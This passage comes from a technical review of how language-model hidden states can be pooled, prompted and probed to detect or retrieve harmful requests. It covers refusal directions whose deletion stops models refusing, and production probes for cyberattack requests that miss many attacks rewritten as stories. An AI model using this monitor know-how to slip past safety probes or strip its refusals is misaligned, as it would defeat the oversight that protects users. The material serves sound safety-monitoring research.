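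The two results are compatible because the angle compares the two directions' weights, while detection depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within each class. A direction that captures only part of the gap can still separate the classes if it captures an even smaller share of the spread.

An invented example with two coordinates, A and B, gives similar numbers. In max-pooled vectors, harmful texts average 10 units higher than harmless ones in A and 1.5 higher in B. In last-token vectors, they average 1.5 higher in A and 10 higher in B, so the two mean-difference directions are 73° apart. Within each class, the max-pooled vectors have a standard deviation of 3 in A and 0.9 in B.

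| Direction applied to the max-pooled vectors | Gap between classes | Spread within a class | Gap ÷ spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on max-pooled vectors | 10.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.99 |
| Fitted on last-token vectors | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

The AUROC values assume independent coordinates with bell-shaped distributions. The borrowed direction keeps less than a third of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, but it also has only a third of the spread. If the spread were 3 in every direction, the borrowed direction's AUROC would be only about 0.76. The high AUROC values in the real models therefore suggest that harmful and harmless prompts differ along several directions, some with a small gap but little noise.

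Llorente-Saguer tested this further by deleting the last-token direction from the vectors and fitting a new one to what was left. For last-token vectors, AUROC fell by 0.28 on average, and in Llama-3.2-1B it fell from 0.999 to 0.601. For max-pooled vectors, it changed by at most 0.02, so they contain plenty of information about harm outside the last-token direction. These tests don't show whether the last-token and max-pooled readings reflect one underlying feature or separate ones.

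For a search, it is better to fit the direction at the position where it will be used. On max-pooled vectors, the last-token direction had an AUROC about 0.05 lower than a direction fitted to those vectors. Sadeghi and Becker saw a similar drop in some of their max-pooling tests, so reusing a direction fitted at another position may explain part of their result, although they took the maximum over scores rather than coordinates.

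### Why chat-template tokens matter

The user's turn could still continue after the last word of a bare prompt, but by the end of the chat template an aligned model is about to help or refuse. This makes the template a good place to read, though it is unclear what the reading measures. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As Llorente-Saguer describes their work, they read harmfulness and refusal as separate signals at different token positions. They then steered the models by adding a direction for each signal to the hidden states as the model ran, and the two directions changed the models' behaviour in different ways.

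Llorente-Saguer constructs his direction at the last template token in the same way that Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) constructed one to control refusal. Deleting Arditi's direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A search that uses this position may therefore partly rank texts by how likely the model is to refuse them. Harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses would then rank too high, and harmful ones that it answers would rank too low. The effect cannot have been large in Llorente-Saguer's test, since his harmless prompts included 250 that resemble harmful ones and reading at the template token still did best.

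*Any-Depth Alignment* compares two reading positions within a model's answers. The researchers took conversations from WildChat and WildJailbreak, two public collections, cut each answer to 500 tokens, and inserted an assistant header every 25 tokens. They then trained linear classifiers (logistic regression) on the hidden state at either the inserted header or the last generated token, using 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. The classifiers trained on the header state did better in every model family tested.

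Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was set up. A cut every 25 tokens often falls in the middle of a sentence, where the last token might be "the" or half of a long word. The state at that token helps predict the next word, and it varies with the token itself as well as with the conversation. The header is always the same, so any difference between two header states must come from the preceding text.

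A token needs more than a fixed position and identity to be informative. When the researchers inserted an ordinary newline in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave a much weaker signal than the header tokens, though it was just as constant. Within the header, the word "assistant" often gave the strongest signal. These results support their view that safety training made the header tokens informative, because the model has often begun refusals right after them.

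Their plots also show that harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer and separated at the header as the answer grew. Llorente-Saguer found nearly perfect separation before any answer, but his prompts were plain requests, while WildJailbreak contains requests written to get around safety training. A template reading that works well on plain requests may therefore work less well on disguised ones. It may also work less well on ordinary documents, which no user has addressed to an assistant. Prompting the model to judge the document is one way to create a similar decision point.

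### Learned weights

A developer who does not know where the evidence lies can let a probe learn the weights. An attention probe has two learned vectors, $q$ to weight the tokens and $\theta$ to score them:

$$f = \sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\theta^{\top}h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^{\top}h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q^{\top}h_s)} .$$

A probe can run several such pairs, called heads, in parallel and add their outputs. EleutherAI also gives each head a learned bias toward early or late tokens. Its training starts with $q$ at zero, so all the weights are equal apart from this bias. The probe therefore begins close to an average and moves away from it only if that fits the data better.

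With eight heads, these attention probes mostly beat the mean, while with one head the results were mixed. On the datasets where the last token beat the mean, eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. This is surprising because a strong enough preference for late tokens would turn an attention probe into a last-token probe, so the probe could represent the better rule but did not reliably learn it. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to the better of the two fixed rules on a given dataset, which makes them useful when the developer does not know which rule is better.

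Learned weights can also fail by concentrating on too few tokens. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which trained probes on small story-writing models, softmax weights often settled on a single token. Plain averages did poorly, probably because they included too many uninformative tokens.

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) learned weights for layers as well as tokens. Their probe makes one vector per layer from all the tokens, then combines the layers. They tested it on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 prompts that people sent to chatbots, using F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold into one number. The table gives the results with Llama-3.2-3B.

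| Rule for combining tokens and layers | Trained parameters | F1 | AUPRC | F1 after training on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or max | 3,000 | 73.5 | 0.812 | 53.3 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | 100,000 | 80.5 | 0.854 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 0.898 | 72.9 |

The order was the same with two other models. The last column shows the F1 on ToxicChat of probes trained on WildGuardMix, the safety collection whose labels annotators often disputed. The simplest rule's F1 fell the most in that test, so the learned weights did more than fit one dataset. But the number of parameters rises along with the F1, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from choosing better tokens and how much from a more powerful classifier. The main results also do not include a last-token hidden-state baseline. The closest is MULI, an earlier method that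 uses the model's scores for the first token of its reply and had an F1 of 77.8.

The middle method in the table squeezes each token's raw score into the range from −1 to 1 before the softmax, so no token can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In the gardening document, the 20 poison tokens could get at most 7% of the weight, compared with 1% under the mean. This extra weight may be enough for chat messages, but it helps little with a document of many pages.

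### Probes on inputs of nearly a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured dilution on much longer inputs. They used short prompts to train probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long test, they placed a harmful request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. Harmless inputs made in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

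| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean probe missed almost every attack, and the attention probe did only slightly better. On short attacks, they had missed 13.69% and 9.98% respectively. A softmax over a million tokens gives even a strongly favoured sentence little weight, as the 0.3% in the gardening example suggests.

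MultiMax replaces the weighted average in each head with the score of its highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h}\max_{t}\; \theta_h^{\top} y_t ,$$

where $y_t$ is the hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it. It missed almost no attacks, but it flagged about one in thirteen harmless inputs, because a million harmless tokens offer many chances for one to score high by accident. When the researchers trained a probe with attention and switched to the maximum only for testing, it flagged 44% of them.

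The last method in the table computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the largest. It missed few attacks and flagged few harmless inputs, without any long training examples. The ordinary attention probe also worked when trained on long inputs, missing 1.34% of attacks and flagging 1.17% of harmless inputs, but that training took 22 times as much compute.

These figures depend on a threshold that the researchers chose on validation data without long inputs, and they penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A search has no threshold, and the table does not rule out that the mean probe ranks long attacks slightly above long harmless inputs. But in a collection of mixed lengths, the long attacks would also be ranked against short texts, whose scores are undiluted. The main comparison has no last-token probe, so it does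 not show how well the final token of a million-token input preserves a request from the beginning.

No probe was best on every test. The windowed probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about the same as the plain attention probe, which missed 43%. Better pooling helps when the harmful passage is short, but not when each of its sentences looks harmless.

### Searching with every token

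Each probe above produces one score for one target domain. A search by similarity to a query can also keep the individual tokens' vectors. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models already trained for retrieval, on eight collections of stored conversations, reports and scientific papers. One of the models, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, normally represents a text by the hidden state at its last token.

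One method runs the query and every stored text through the model once and keeps the final-layer state of each content token. For each query token, it finds the 64 most similar token states in the whole collection. Each text is scored by the highest similarity among its own tokens in those 64. A text with no tokens there gets the lowest of the 64 similarities, or zero if that is negative. The method averages each text's scores over the query tokens, puts the average on the same scale as the ordinary similarity between whole-text vectors, and weights the two equally.

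With no further training, recall at 10 rose from 62.5% to 73.8% on average with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. NDCG at 10, a measure that gives more credit for relevant texts near the top, rose from 48.0% to 59.9%. A small trained adjustment to the query tokens raised recall to 75.7% and NDCG to 62.3%. Most of the gain came from questions about past conversations, where the answer may be a single remark. On LongMemEval, which tests such questions, recall rose from 59.2% to 95.4%. Recall did not change on MLDR, a collection of long documents where the single vector already reached 96.0%.

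A simpler baseline that added BM25 keyword scores to the single-vector similarity achieved much of the improvement, raising average recall to 69.7%. BM25 alone reached 63.3%, slightly more than the single vector. So a large part of the information the last token had lost was about which words the text contained, and a developer can recover that without storing more hidden states.

How the token scores are combined also matters. A common alternative, MaxSim, counts each text's best match for every query token, however poor. It averaged 67.8% and did worse than the single vector on financial reports and one set of scientific papers. Counting only matches that rank among the best in the whole collection avoids rewarding a text for weak matches.

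Luo and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them improved. Without training, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 11.3 points for the four models that use a last-token vector and from 1.7 to 7.0 points for the four that use a mean. This fits the idea that the last token loses more detail than the mean, but the models also differ in size and training.

The queries were for particular facts, and the data was unrelated to safety. A query such as "requests for dangerous instructions" describes a type of text, and its tokens might match a news report about poison just as well as a request for it. The results are also for recall and NDCG, so they do not show how much P@k would change.

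The main drawback is storage. On one set of conversations, with the smaller Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the index grew about 69-fold, from 2.2 to 154 mebibytes. Reducing each number to four bits cut the index to 26 mebibytes and lowered recall by only 0.2 points. For the million documents considered earlier, with 70 tokens each and 4,096 numbers per token, one layer's states would take about 570 gigabytes uncompressed, compared with 8 gigabytes for one vector per document.

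## Prompts that make the last token describe the text

Pooling rules select or combine the hidden states that a model produces for a text. A prompt changes the last of those states, because it changes what the model has to predict next. The developer still runs the model once per document and stores one vector, and the only extra computation is for a few more tokens. Prompts greatly raise scores on sentence similarity, but in document search the benefit depends heavily on the model and the wording.

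### PromptEOL

PromptEOL, the method from *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, puts the text in a template ending in `means in one word: "` and reads the hidden state at the final quotation mark. The model runs only once and does not generate the word that would come next.

Thousands of unrelated sentences could continue in the same way as the dog sentence does after "cat". At the quotation mark, the likely next tokens are words such as "chase" or "pursuit", which suit few unrelated sentences. The last step of the model's computation shows why this brings similar sentences together. Let $u_w$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. For two texts with final-layer states $r_1$ and $r_2$,

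$$\log\frac{P_1(w)}{P_2(w)} = u_w^{\top}(r_1 - r_2) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every token. If both texts lead to the same predictions, the left side is zero for every token, so $u_w^{\top}(r_1 - r_2)$ must be the same number across the whole vocabulary. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a state has only a few thousand coordinates, so this is normally possible only if the two states are equal. At the quotation mark, that makes sentences with the same one-word summary close together. At "cat", it does the same for unrelated sentences that both need a full stop. The argument is exact only for identical predictions at the final layer, and several of the methods below read a slightly earlier one.

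The words "in one word" make a large difference. When the template stops at "means", the model tends to start a long explanation, often with the word "The". For the sentence "A jockey riding a horse.", the hidden state was closest to the vocabulary vector for "The" without those words and to the one for "Equestrian" with them.

The paper tested the method on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning, a task called semantic textual similarity (STS). The score is the Spearman correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarities, multiplied by 100, so 100 means that both put the pairs in the same order. These are the averages for OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022:

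| Reading | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| Last token of the sentence | 46.22 |
| Average over the sentence's tokens | 49.69 |
| Last token of a prompt ending in "means" | 59.14 |
| PromptEOL | 72.10 |

PromptEOL scored 26 points higher than the plain last token, and half of that gain came from the one-word limit. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 73.18, and the one with 66 billion scored 68.84.

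The template helps mainly at its last token. Lin and colleagues compared ways of pooling LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states with the PromptEOL template. On STS, the last token scored 74.88 and the mean over tokens scored 51.51. The gap was smaller on 32 datasets from the MTEB benchmark, covering retrieval, reranking, clustering and two kinds of classification. The last token averaged 44.57 on these and the mean 40.82, though the mean was better at classifying pairs of texts.

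### Later versions of the method

A single word may capture only one aspect of a text. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models*, give the example of a negative film review. With PromptEOL, the model's most likely next words were mostly common words with little meaning. They included "movie", but none reflected the reviewer's opinion. Their method, MetaEOL, averages the vectors from eight prompts, two each for topic classification, sentiment, paraphrase and information extraction. For a sentence that praised a film as "a small gem", a topic prompt made "Culture" a likely next word, and a paraphrase prompt made words such as "intelligent" and "clever" likely.

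MetaEOL raised the average STS score from 70.03 to 75.96 with LLaMA-2-7B, from 73.32 to 76.09 with Mistral-7B, and from 71.90 to 77.35 with LLaMA-3-8B. However, the developer has to run every document eight times, once per prompt. Averaging is also a drawback when searching for a single target such as harmful intent, because if only one of the eight prompts brings it out, that prompt contributes only an eighth of the average.

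Under causal attention, the states of early tokens reflect only part of the context. Echo embeddings address this by repeating the text and reading the second copy, where the state at "dog" can draw on "chasing a cat" from the first. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, echo embeddings with LLaMA-2-7B scored 66.05 on STS, well above the 47.06 for a plain average but below PromptEOL. Lin and colleagues tested combining the two methods by placing the second copy inside the PromptEOL template.

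Token Prepending takes the last token's state from one layer and puts it at the front of the next layer's input, where every token can attend to it. Hierarchical token prepending, a later version, divides the text into blocks and gives each block its own summary token, so that the information in a long text does not have to pass through a single token. Contrastive Prompting runs an auxiliary prompt and uses its activations to steer the last token's state away from inessential information.

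ReverseEOL, which Lin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, also runs the text backwards. The model reads "cat a chasing is dog little The" in a template that begins "This reversed sentence", and the program averages the resulting vector with the one from the original text. In the reversed text, the state at "is" can include information from "cat a chasing", which is unavailable in the original order because those words come later.

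Lin and colleagues reran most of these methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the change each one made to the average score.

| Method | STS | MTEB, all 32 datasets | MTEB, retrieval only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo with PromptEOL | +0.29 | +2.71 | −1.19 |
| Contrastive Prompting | +0.22 | +1.00 | +1.30 |
| Token Prepending | +0.31 | +1.99 | +2.92 |
| MetaEOL | +3.07 | not tested | not tested |
| ReverseEOL | +3.81 | +5.34 | +7.23 |

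The baseline is PromptEOL, except in the STS column for Contrastive Prompting and Token Prepending, where it is a version of the prompt that begins "After thinking step by step". Not all of the smaller gains carried over to another model, Mistral-7B. Contrastive Prompting and Token Prepending slightly lowered its MTEB average, and echo embeddings lowered its retrieval score by 6.65 points, while ReverseEOL raised the retrieval score by 5.23.

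Reversal accounts for only part of ReverseEOL's gain. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the words at random instead, the combined vector still gained 3.64 points on MTEB and 1.86 on STS, compared with 5.34 and 3.81 for reversal. Combining PromptEOL with the step-by-step prompt did worse than the step-by-step prompt alone. A second word order, even a random one, therefore adds information that a second instruction does not. ReverseEOL takes about twice as long to run, but the index does not grow because the two vectors are combined into one.

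Differences between layers can be larger than any STS gain in the table. PromptEOL with LLaMA-2-7B scored 70.03 at the final layer in Lei and colleagues' paper and 74.88 at layer 27 in Lin and colleagues', a difference of 4.85 points. Lin and colleagues warn that earlier papers often compared prompts at different layers, and they read each baseline at the same layer as its reversed version.

Their own figure for plain averaging, 47.06, may still have this problem, because it matches Lei and colleagues' final-layer result to two decimal places on all seven datasets. Some of the 28-point gap between that figure and PromptEOL's 74.88 may therefore come from the choice of layer. When both readings come from the final layer, as in Lei and colleagues' paper, the gap is 23 points.

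### From sentence similarity to document search

An STS test compares pairs of short sentences, whereas a search has to pick a few relevant texts out of a large collection. In *PromptReps*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompted states work for search without further training. Their prompt gives the model a passage and the instruction `Use one word to represent the passage in a retrieval task`, and asks for the word in lower case. It then starts the assistant's answer with `The word is "`. Queries get the same prompt with "query" in place of "passage".

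PromptReps takes the final-layer hidden state and the next-token scores at the final quotation mark. It compares hidden states by cosine similarity. From the next-token scores, it keeps only those of words that occur in the passage, drops common words such as "the", and stores at most 128 of the rest as word weights. For "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the largest weights go to "fox" and "dog". A hybrid search puts the hidden-state and word-weight similarities on the same scale and averages them.

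The table gives the results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. BEIR is a collection of search datasets on subjects from finance to medicine, and the researchers used 13 of them. MS MARCO contains web passages and search queries. MRR@10 is the average over all queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. Both measures are multiplied by 100.

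| Method | BEIR, NDCG at 10 | MS MARCO, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 43.70 | 18.75 |
| Prompted hidden state | 36.58 | 17.54 |
| Next-token scores | 34.64 | 20.85 |
| Hidden state and next-token scores | 44.43 | 24.62 |

On its own, the hidden state did worse than keyword search (BM25). The gap was widest on a few datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. There the hidden state scored 19.64 and BM25 scored 63.30. The next-token scores from the same run of the model reached 44.75, so the model had encoded many of the important words, but the similarity between hidden states did not reflect them. The hidden state beat BM25 on financial questions and on finding related scientific papers. A search for a target domain may be more like these tasks, since it depends less on particular names.

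Zhuang and colleagues also tested the same model without the prompt, reading the state at an added end-of-text token. Without further training, this gave an MRR@10 of 0.0, compared with 17.54 for the prompted state. The gap exaggerates the prompt's advantage over an ordinary last-token embedding. In ordinary training, the text after an end marker is usually a new document, so keeping information about the old one there does little to improve the model's predictions. The state at the passage's own last word might have done better.

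The prompt's advantage also disappeared with training. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, the end marker scored 27.88 and the prompted state 28.48. With all 490,000 examples, the end marker scored 42.77 and the prompted state 42.58.

One prompt contained the instruction but left out `The word is "`, so the program read the hidden state at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That state scored 0.00 on all three test sets. Zhuang and colleagues explain that the model would begin its answer with a general word such as "The", whatever the passage was about. Yet the probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly at the assistant header. This position probably worked for the probes but not for the similarity search because the two methods score states differently. A trained probe can ignore what all the states have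 in common and rely on small differences, while cosine similarity compares the whole vectors.

The model matters as much as the prompt. The hybrid search beat BM25 on MS MARCO with every model Zhuang and colleagues tried except Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose hidden states ranked passages poorly. Phi-3-mini, with about half as many parameters, did much better. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B did better than its base version.

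Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DiffRetriever*, reran PromptReps on two models. Searching with the hidden state alone gave an MRR@10 of 17.8 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 10.0 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On seven BEIR datasets, the hybrid search averaged 50.3 with Llama, which was better than BM25 keyword search at 47.2, but 44.1 with Qwen, which was worse.

Asking for several words and keeping a vector for each did not reliably help. It raised the hidden-state score on MS MARCO from 10.0 to 14.2 with Qwen but lowered it from 17.8 to 15.1 with Llama. Across the two models, three test sets and three kinds of score, 11 of the 18 results got worse.

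Wang and colleagues also tested two diffusion language models, Dream and LLaDA, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. Every token in these models can attend to every other, so causal attention does not affect the average of their states. Without a prompt, that average still had an MRR@10 of only 3.4 with Dream and 1.4 with LLaDA. The state at a single blank after a PromptReps-style prompt reached 8.6 with Dream and 15.8 with LLaDA. So the prompt must do more than make up for causal attention, which supports the view that it changes what the state describes.

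### General prompts and prompts that name the domain

PromptEOL and PromptReps prompt the model for a one-word summary without specifying which aspect of the text it should capture. Suppose a user writes that a character in a novel needs to poison a rival and asks which garden plants would work. The summary might be "poison", "novel" or "plants". Only "poison" would place the text near other requests for poison, and it would place the text just as close to a news report about a poisoning. The prompt could instead name the target domain, for example with the question "Does this text request help with poisoning someone?", so that the next word has to be "yes" or "no".

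The more specific prompt takes more compute if the developer has several targets. One set of summary vectors can serve any number of searches, but a prompt about poison produces vectors made for that subject. To search for malware next, the developer has to run all million documents through the model again. Lei and colleagues considered writing a separate prompt for each task but rejected the idea for general-purpose embeddings because it is impractical and the vectors may work poorly on other tasks. Neither objection matters much for a developer with one target domain.

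Examples can also give the model information about the domain. In *Effective Dense Retrieval using Only In-Context Examples*, Jedidi, Ali and colleagues (2026) introduce RICE, which puts ten query-document pairs before each text, along with a one-word summary of each example document. With Qwen3-8B, average recall at 100 on ten BEIR datasets rose from 50.3% using PromptReps to 53.9% using RICE. With Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 53.4% to 55.8%. BM25 reached 50.4%, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for retrieval, reached 64.5%.

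The researchers then varied the examples to find out why they helped. These are the recall figures for Qwen3.5-9B on NFCorpus, a biomedical collection, and SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers:

| Examples in the prompt | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 45.7% |
| Queries with relevant documents | 34.3% | 47.8% |
| Queries with random documents from the same collection | 34.6% | 49.7% |
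| Queries with relevant documents from a news collection | 31.2% | 45.7% |

Random pairs from the target collection worked at least as well as correct ones, while correct pairs from a different collection hardly helped. Leaving the one-word summaries blank gave the same 34.3% recall on NFCorpus, but using ten unrelated words such as "violin" and "saddle" lowered it to 26.8%. Jedidi and colleagues conclude that the examples help mainly by showing the model the language of the task and domain.

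A developer could therefore try putting typical documents from the collection in the prompt before labelling any. But RICE matches queries to documents within one subject, while a search for harmful requests has to separate texts that share a subject and much of their vocabulary, such as a request for a poison recipe and a pharmacist's warning. Showing the model the vocabulary of poisoning would not necessarily help it tell those two apart.

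### Probes after a relevance question

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, tested a prompt containing a search query, a passage and instructions for grading the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They read the hidden state at the last input token, just before the model answered, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict people's grades. They also let the model answer so they could compare its grades with the probes' predictions.

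The main test used 11,386 query-passage pairs from 54 queries, and six instruction-tuned models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. All passages for a query went into the same data split, and the researchers chose the layer using queries outside the test set. The probes worked poorly in early layers and best in middle to late ones. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

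| Model | Grade 1 or higher: probe | Grade 1 or higher: model's answer | Grade 2 or higher: probe | Grade 2 or higher: model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.272 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.364 | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.375 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.185 | 0.248 | 0.168 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.379 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.331 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.182 |

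When any relevance counted, the probe matched human judgments better than the model's answer did in five of the six models. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between test groups, which was often 0.05 to 0.10. At the stricter threshold, the Qwen models' answers did better than their probes. That threshold matters for a safety search, which has to reject texts that are only on the same topic, such as grade 1 passages.

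Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state can contain a better estimate of relevance than its answer does. More simply, part of the gap may come from several models grading too generously. Aya-Expanse gave the top grade to 37.0% of the passages it graded, compared with 5.7% in the human labels. The probe learned from human labels, so it could also learn how strictly people graded. Overly generous grades lower a model's kappa even if it puts the passages in the right order, but P@k depends only on the order. A fairer test for search would rank the passages by the probe's score and by the probability the model gives to high grades, and then compare the top of each list.

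The experiment did not include a reading of the hidden state without a prompt, so it does not show how much the question improved that state, but it does show that a linear probe can partly recover a judgement from it. The method is also practical for a search with one target. A search engine would have to run the model on every pair of query and document, but a developer looking for one kind of harmful request puts one description in the prompt and runs the model once per document.

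### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a prompt can affect the results as much as a new method does. Lin and colleagues tried six prompts on four models that were not trained to produce embeddings. Two of the prompts had nearly the same meaning: `Summarize sentence: "[text]" in one word: "` and `The representative word for sentence: "[text]" is: "`. With Mistral-7B, the first scored 75.43 on STS and the second 59.60. With the other three models, the first was about five points better. The best prompt was different for each model, so a wording that works well for one may not work well for another.

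The same happens in document search. When Zhuang and colleagues removed the phrase "in a retrieval task" from one of their prompts, the hidden state's MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell from 16.26 to 12.52. Jedidi and colleagues compared the PromptReps wording with their own, without any examples, on Qwen3.5-9B. Jedidi's wording lowered recall at 100 from 81.8% to 68.8% on a set of general questions but raised it from 90.3% to 96.2% on a test of scientific claims. The average over ten datasets changed by only 1.2 points, much less than the results on these two.

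Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this more systematically for models already trained to produce embeddings. They ran six such models, with up to 0.6 billion parameters, on 11 datasets with about 40 short instructions for each. For a typical combination of model and dataset, the standard deviation of the scores was 2% to 6% of their mean. For some combinations with BGE models, it was 30% to 45%.

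That was enough to change which model ranked first. bge-large ranked fifth of six when all the models used their default instructions, and third when it alone switched to its best instruction for each dataset. The smallest BGE model rose from last to first when it had its best instructions and all the others had their worst. Most models' published scores were also above the median score from other reasonable instructions, so published results may be somewhat optimistic.

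These figures do not carry over directly to untrained models, whose hidden states have not been adjusted to suit an instruction. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such models can be at least as sensitive to wording. Comparing the text's last token with a single prompt therefore tests that prompt as much as the reading position. Running several wordings and reporting the spread would show whether the advantage depends on one of them. The variation can also help a developer who has some labelled documents. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that trying even a few instructions can gain up to 10 percentage points.

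### Evidence on harmful text

No published study appears to compare the P@k of plain last-token and prompt-based embeddings on harmful or other safety-relevant text. The studies above mostly use general search or similarity tests, and they report NDCG, MRR, recall or correlation.

In the closest result on harmful requests, Llorente-Saguer found that a fitted direction detects more of them at the last token of the chat template than at the last token of the bare prompt. Like PromptEOL, the template adds text after the request, but it does not ask for a summary or name a target. The result does not show how a summary prompt would compare with the template, or how well either would work on a large collection of ordinary documents.

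Lin and colleagues' MTEB tests include one safety-related dataset, in which a classifier has to recognise toxic comments. Across all seven classification datasets in the tests, accuracy averaged 71.97% with the last token of the PromptEOL template and 63.29% with the mean of the hidden states. Both readings used the prompt, though, and the average is weak evidence about toxicity in particular.

This and the retrieval results make it likely that a suitable prompt would improve a search that ranks texts by their similarity to a few known harmful requests. Changing what the last-token state describes matters most in such a search, because cosine similarity includes the parts of the state that only help to predict the next word. The benefit is less certain for a linear probe trained on many labelled examples. In Zhuang and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples removed nearly all of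 the prompt's advantage, but that training changed the whole model. A probe can only reweight the states it is given, so a prompt may still help a probe when it would no longer help a fine-tuned model.

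## Ranking texts by similarity or by a linear probe

Once the developer has one vector $v$ per document, a scoring rule turns each vector into a number. Scoring rules differ in how many labelled texts they need and in how they handle the parts of the vector unrelated to the target domain.

### Scoring formulas and the labels they need

The simplest rule needs one example from the target domain. If the example has the vector $e$, its cosine similarity to a document is

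$$\cos(e,v)=\frac{e^{\top}v}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With $m$ examples, the developer can scale each to length one and average them into a single vector $\bar e$. Then

$$\cos(\bar e,v)=\frac{1}{\lVert\bar e\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(e_i,v),$$

so this gives the same order as averaging the similarities to the separate examples. A handful of examples smooths out the quirks of any one of them. But the average of three poison requests and three malware requests may be far from both kinds, in which case it is better to rank by the highest similarity to any single example.

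Linear scores have the form $\theta^{\top}v$ and usually need examples of other texts as well. Let $\mu_1$ be the average vector of the target texts, $\mu_0$ that of the others, and $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much texts of the same class vary in each direction. Two common choices are

$$\theta_{\text{mean}}=\mu_1-\mu_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{Fisher}}=\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

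The mean-difference direction points from one average to the other. The Fisher direction also gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. Logistic regression instead finds the weights and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta^{\top}v_i+b)}\right)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a target text and −1 for any other, and $c$ sets the penalty on large weights. The constant $b$ adds the same amount to every score, so it does not affect the ranking.

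The mean difference needs relatively few labels because it requires only two averages. Llorente-Saguer, for example, fitted his directions on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The Fisher direction needs many more. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer texts than coordinates it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,944 labelled answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment, so they added a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal:

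$$\theta_{\lambda}=(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean-difference direction, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes more use of the covariance. Logistic regression also depends on its penalty when labels are scarce, because many sets of weights then separate the training texts perfectly. Logistic regression gives the same direction as Fisher's formula when there is enough data and the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

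An obvious difference needs fewer labels than a subtle one, so no fixed minimum applies. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), which combines nonlinear predictors from all layers, used as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept.

### Centring and whitening

Raw cosine similarity can mislead when all the vectors have a large part in common. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, although they agree only in the first coordinate. If every text has a 10 there, that coordinate can't help a search distinguish between texts. Centring subtracts the average vector from each one. Here, subtracting the average, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. Two vectors centred on their own average always have a cosine of −1, but in a larger collection the cosine depends on how the two texts differ from the average.

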